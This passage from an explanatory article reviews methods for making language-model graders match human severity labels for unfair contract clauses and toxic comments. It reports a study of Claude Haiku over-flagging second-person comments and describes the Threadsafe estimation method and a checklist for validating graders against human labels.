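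Singhal and colleagues included two examples in their prompt. The clearly unfair clause lets a customer replace the supplier's staff "with or without cause", and the potentially unfair one obliges a provider to act "promptly". They gave no example of a fair clause and no pair of similar clauses with different labels, so the prompt didn't show how vague a word must be to make a clause unfair.

*RAFT* (2021), a benchmark for classifying texts from a few examples, has fuller instructions based on the CLAUDETTE rules. But the instructions require labellers to mark clearly unfair sentences as potentially unfair, so a RAFT score can't measure whether the rules restore the severe label.

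Examples do help in related tasks. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had open models score texts from 1 to 9 for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. On the immigration texts, five scored examples raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.63 to 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 0.81 to 0.87 for a 72-billion-parameter one. Examples picked to mark particular points on the scale were not consistently better than random ones. That gives some reason to doubt that boundary examples would be better, although Licht and colleagues did not test pairs of similar texts on either side of a boundary.

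Examples can also distort the scores. Li and colleagues began their study after a single example worth 4 points changed a model's scores for unrelated answers in a test of a financial assistant. They got the best agreement with people by including a reference answer worth full marks. A harm grader can't use quite the same method, because their reference was an ideal answer to the same question, and a contract clause has no equivalent. It is safer to include an example of every level and check whether changing the examples changes the scores.

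### Asking several narrower questions

A user can ask the model factual questions about a clause, rather than how unfair it is, and apply a fixed rule to the answers to get the label. For a termination clause, the questions might be whether the provider may end the contract, whether it needs a stated reason, and whether it must give notice. The model then doesn't have to interpret "clearly" or choose an accusatory label.

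Panarelli and colleagues compared three ways to divide the task of finding unfair clauses. The first covered all nine types of clause in one prompt. The second asked a separate yes-or-no question about each type. The third asked, for each type, whether the clause concerned it and, if so, whether the clause was unfair. They dropped the statement that a clause is "always unfair" from the unfairness question to avoid biasing the answer. The table gives macro-F1, with recall in brackets.

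| Model | One prompt | Nine questions, no examples | Two steps, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.49 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.75) | 0.72 (0.71) |
| Codestral 22B | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.86) | 0.47 (0.85) |
| Phi3 14B | 0.33 (0.58) | 0.41 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.82) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 (0.61) | 0.47 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.71) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.16 (0.80) | 0.29 (0.70) |

Asking Codestral and Mistral nine separate questions caught far more unfair clauses but added so many false alarms that macro-F1 barely rose or fell. The filtering step removed many of those false alarms but needed up to 18 prompts per sentence. Panarelli and colleagues merged the two unfair labels, so their results support splitting the question as a way to detect unfairness but don't show that it restores the more severe label.

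The models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested on hate speech applied a higher threshold to questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide than to the other questions. If the rule for "severe" requires a "yes" to one of those questions, a model that reads them literally will still under-label. Asking the questions one at a time left the models' overall strictness largely unchanged. Two answer options are probably better than five for such questions. The genocide question in the hate speech corpus had already been reduced to two because people used the five inconsistently.

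### Comparing texts in pairs

Some models bunch their scores so tightly that no cut-off can separate the texts. In the study by Licht and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave either a 1 or an 8 to most campaign advertisements. Asking which of two texts is more severe avoids the numbers altogether. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the answers into a scale:

P(i is judged worse than j) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

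Here zᵢ is the estimated severity of text i. A text one unit above another should be judged worse 73% of the time, and one two units above it 88% of the time. The scores are relative, so even a batch of harmless texts has a highest-scoring one. People therefore have to label texts at several points along the ranking to find where "severe" begins.

Comparing every pair among 1,000 clauses would take 499,500 prompts. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends fitting the scale to a small subset of pairs instead. *Introspective X Training* (2026) did this to rank documents by their usefulness for training. It put each document in seven comparisons, randomised the order within each pair, and sorted the results into buckets. It found that seven comparisons per document were enough for a stable ranking. At that rate, 1,000 clauses would take 3,500 prompts.

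The gain from comparisons may not justify even that. Licht and colleagues found comparisons better than plain scores, but scores weighted by the model's probabilities did as well or better when the prompt had five examples. For the largest Qwen model, the rank correlations on the three datasets were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 with comparisons and 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with weighted scores. Models can also be poor at comparing. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested older open models and found that their best agreement with people about which reply was more aggressive was a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

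### Lowering the threshold for "severe"

A weighted score is the average of the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, with those probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The score works well for ranking texts, but rounding it to the nearest label pulls uncertain cases towards the middle. Setting a cut-off on the score, or directly on the probability of "severe", is a better way to recover severe cases.

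In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 clauses are clearly unfair. The model assigns "clearly unfair" a probability of at least 0.50 for only 40 clauses, and 30 of those are in fact clearly unfair. In the last column, each missed clause counts five times as much as a false alarm.

| Lowest probability counted as severe | Severe clauses found | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
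| 0.50 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 360 |
| 0.30 | 55 | 35 | 61% | 260 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 95 | 44% | 220 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 230 | 28% | 280 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 finds 20 more severe clauses and adds 60 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a severe clause is worse than raising three false alarms. Lowering it again to 0.10 finds 15 more severe clauses and adds 135 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than nine false alarms.

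If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold can be calculated without a table from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a clause is severe, and count a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of C. Withholding the label gives an average loss of Cp and applying it gives an average loss of 1 − p, so applying it is better whenever p is above 1 / (1 + C). With C = 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17.

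Model probabilities are often inaccurate, and sometimes users can't get them. Licht and colleagues found that the larger Llama model put so much probability on one number that weighting by probability hardly changed its scores. When they tested GPT-4o, the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine permitted scores was missing. They also avoided step-by-step reasoning because earlier work had found that it can collapse the spread of probabilities, so step-by-step reasoning and probability weighting may not combine well.

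### Refitting the cut-off on human labels

A user can choose the cut-off with a small set of human labels instead of assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. People label a sample of texts, and the user sorts the sample by the model's score and picks the cut-off with the lowest total error, weighting each kind of mistake by how serious it is. This method uses the texts that the model will grade, whereas contextual calibration measures the model's bias toward each label on an empty text.

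The threshold stops being right when the mix of texts changes. At 0.20, the invented model finds 75% of severe clauses and wrongly flags 10.6% of the rest. If severe clauses made up 2% of a new batch of 1,000 instead of 10%, the same error rates would give 15 correct severe labels and about 103 false alarms, and precision would fall from 44% to 13%.

Refitting also can't repair a poor ranking, as Guo and Yuan found in nine of their 45 cases. A single cut-off doesn't correct errors that vary by subject. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Lowering the threshold for both groups would catch more hateful comments about gay people but also add false alarms among comments about Muslims.

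### Training on more severe examples

When a model can't recognise severe texts, training it on labelled examples addresses the cause directly. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model than the ones they prompted, on pairs of texts that people had compared. On grandstanding, it reached a rank correlation of 0.67 with 500 pairs, compared with 0.66 for the best prompted model. With 2,000 pairs, it roughly matched or beat almost all the prompted models on all three datasets. But Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on the immigration texts with all 2,729 pairs than with 500.

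A trained classifier is also faster to run. Panarelli and colleagues trained theirs in 17 to 25 minutes, and it took 1 or 2 milliseconds per clause, while the general models took 1 to 5 seconds. The main expense is the human labels, and new ones are needed when companies change the wording of their contracts.

Where severe examples are scarce, developers can add generated ones, as Singhal and colleagues did for BERT. But adding too many biases the classifier toward the severe label. Suppose half of the training examples are severe but only 5% of real clauses are. The true odds are 1 to 19, so a classifier that learned the training proportions well would overstate the odds that a clause is severe by a factor of 19. A clause with a 10% chance of being severe would get a probability of 68%. Dividing the classifier's odds by 19 or refitting the cut-off on a realistic sample corrects this.

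### When the errors follow the word "you"

All of these corrections can bring the number of severe labels closer to the human total while leaving many individual labels wrong. If the wrong labels are concentrated in one kind of text, any comparison between kinds of text will be wrong too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) documents a large error of this sort.

Researchers have long reported that online discussions become more toxic as they go on, mostly using Perspective, a Google tool that closes at the end of 2026. Yue asked whether language models could replace it. The main test used 1.25 million comments from news sites. For 7.6% of the comments, at least half of the human raters had chosen the toxic label, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% as toxic.

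Haiku's false alarm rate rose sharply with the use of "you" and similar words, from 12% of non-toxic comments with none to 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, judged against the other raters, the rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The extra false alarms don't seem to be cases of rudeness that the raters missed, because the rate still rose from 8% to 43% among comments on which no rater had recorded any kind of complaint.

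The error affects trends because commenters address people more often in replies than in opening comments. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. With Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, whereas it fell by 0.12 points with the human labels.

Yue then tried to remove the false rise, which is measured as the model's trend minus the human trend. The starting values differ slightly because the tests used different samples and runs.

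| Change | False rise before | False rise after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting "you" as "they" in the comments | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Asking for a 0–100 rating and flagging as many comments as people did | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Adding eight labelled examples | 1.24 | 1.53 |
| Letting Haiku reason at length | 1.24 | 2.07 |
| Showing the comment being answered (replies only) | 1.29 | 1.59 |
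| Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates | 1.05 | 2.14 |

The rewriting test shows that the pronoun itself caused most of the false rise. Rewriting comments isn't a practical remedy, because it changes what people wrote and also made Haiku miss more toxic comments. Refitting the cut-off for the 0–100 rating on 500 human labels left a false rise of 0.41.

The standard correction for error rates made the estimated trend less accurate. It divides the trend by the share of toxic comments flagged minus the share of non-toxic comments flagged, which was about 0.46 for Haiku. This works if errors are spread evenly, because even errors flatten a trend. But Haiku's errors had created the trend, so dividing by this number more than doubled it, from 0.93 to 2.02.

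### Why agreement did not expose the fault

Cohen's kappa depends on how many errors a model makes, not on where in a conversation they fall. Yue gives an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic ones at the top of the thread, plus one percentage point more at each level down. Its kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

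In the news comments, even a kappa of 0.9 would be compatible with any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. When seven models each flagged about as many comments as people did, Claude Sonnet agreed best with the human labels (0.33) but had the largest false rise (0.49). Gemma agreed less (0.26) and had no detectable false rise.

Agreement was still informative about general quality. Haiku's kappa of 0.25 was well below the 0.43 of a single human rater, which was a good reason to be wary of relying on Haiku's labels. But kappa didn't show that the errors grew with the depth of the thread. To find that out, a researcher has to calculate the false alarm rate at each depth.

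### Estimating a trend with Threadsafe

Yue's alternative, Threadsafe, uses the model's scores to decide which comments people should label, and uses the human labels to correct the result. It has five steps:

1. Score every comment with the language model and some cheap classifiers.
2. Have people label a small pilot sample, which takes a tenth of the labelling budget.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
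4. Choose more comments for people to label in four rounds, refitting the statistical model as labels arrive. Favour comments that affect the trend strongly and whose labels are hard to predict.
5. Add up the predictions for all comments and correct them with the errors found in the labelled ones.

The last step, leaving aside the pilot sample, uses this formula:

estimate = Σ bᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

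The first sum covers all comments, and the second covers only those that people labelled. Here bᵢ is the weight of comment i in the trend, pᵢ is its predicted probability of being toxic, Zᵢ is its human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), and πᵢ is the chance that the method selects it.

A simple total, with every weight equal to 1, shows why this works. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 comments add up to 220 toxic ones, and people label 100 of the comments, each chosen with a one-in-ten chance. If the predictions for those 100 add up to 22 but people find only 8 toxic, the predicted total for the sample is 14 too high. Each labelled comment stands for ten, so we subtract 140 from 220 and estimate 80 toxic comments. The estimate varies from sample to sample, but the errors cancel out on average however bad the predictions are, so bad predictions only make it less precise.

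Yue tested the method in simulations on fully human-labelled datasets. Its 95% intervals contained the true trend about 95% of the time, even with only 250 human labels. With the same number of labels, the intervals from a method that samples comments evenly contained it 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no change. Measuring whether toxic comments provoke toxic replies took 8,000 to 16,000 labels in most of the cases where the method could detect a model's error at all.

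The problem is weaker outside news sites. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, when the prompt matched what the raters had judged, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. In conversations with chatbots, a second-person word made no overall difference. All the texts were in English, and the only commercial models tested were Claude models.

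Threadsafe corrects a total or a trend but leaves the individual labels unchanged. When Haiku's ratings flagged about as many comments as people did, its kappa was 0.31. With equal totals, that kappa means people had called only about 36% of the flagged comments toxic. A researcher estimating how much toxicity a site has could use that total, but a moderator deleting the flagged comments would be wrong nearly two times in three. For decisions about individual people or contracts, someone has to review each case.

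### Checking a model before relying on it

A user can find most of these faults with a few hundred human labels if the sample is chosen to include enough severe texts. If 5% of all the texts were severe, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 severe ones.

1. **Write the rules first.** Have at least two people label each text by the same written definitions without seeing the model's answer. Recheck the largest disagreements with the model, because the first human label may be the mistake. When Licht and colleagues had four annotators compare texts that the model and the original human scores ranked very differently, they mostly sided with the model.
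2. **Sample from every label the model gave.** Label all or most of the texts it called severe, then a large share of those one level below, where most missed cases are likely to be, and some of those it called harmless. Include enough of each kind of text that the results will compare, such as long and short threads or comments about different groups.
3. **Weight the results by how each text was chosen.** Suppose a model calls 40 clauses severe, 360 moderate and 600 harmless. People label all 40, a third of the moderate ones and a sixth of the harmless ones, and find 30, 20 and 1 severe clauses. The estimated number of severe clauses is 30 + 20 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 96, so recall is 31%. Without the weights it would look like 59%. The harmless group is the weak point, since one severe clause in a sample of 100 is consistent with anything from almost none to about 30 in the whole group.
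4. **Compute the same numbers for every level.** These are the model's count compared with the estimated human count, recall, precision, and the mean signed severity error. For the severe level, also record which labels the missed cases received.
5. **Repeat those numbers for each kind of text.** If the false alarm rate or recall differs much between groups, one cut-off won't fix the labels, and any comparison of the groups should rest on human labels weighted as in step 3.
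6. **Choose the correction on one half of the sample and test it on the other.** If severe texts have clearly higher scores than moderate ones, move the cut-off. If the scores overlap, try better definitions or narrower questions first, then training.

The check needs repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the source of the texts changes, and companies can update a commercial model without warning.
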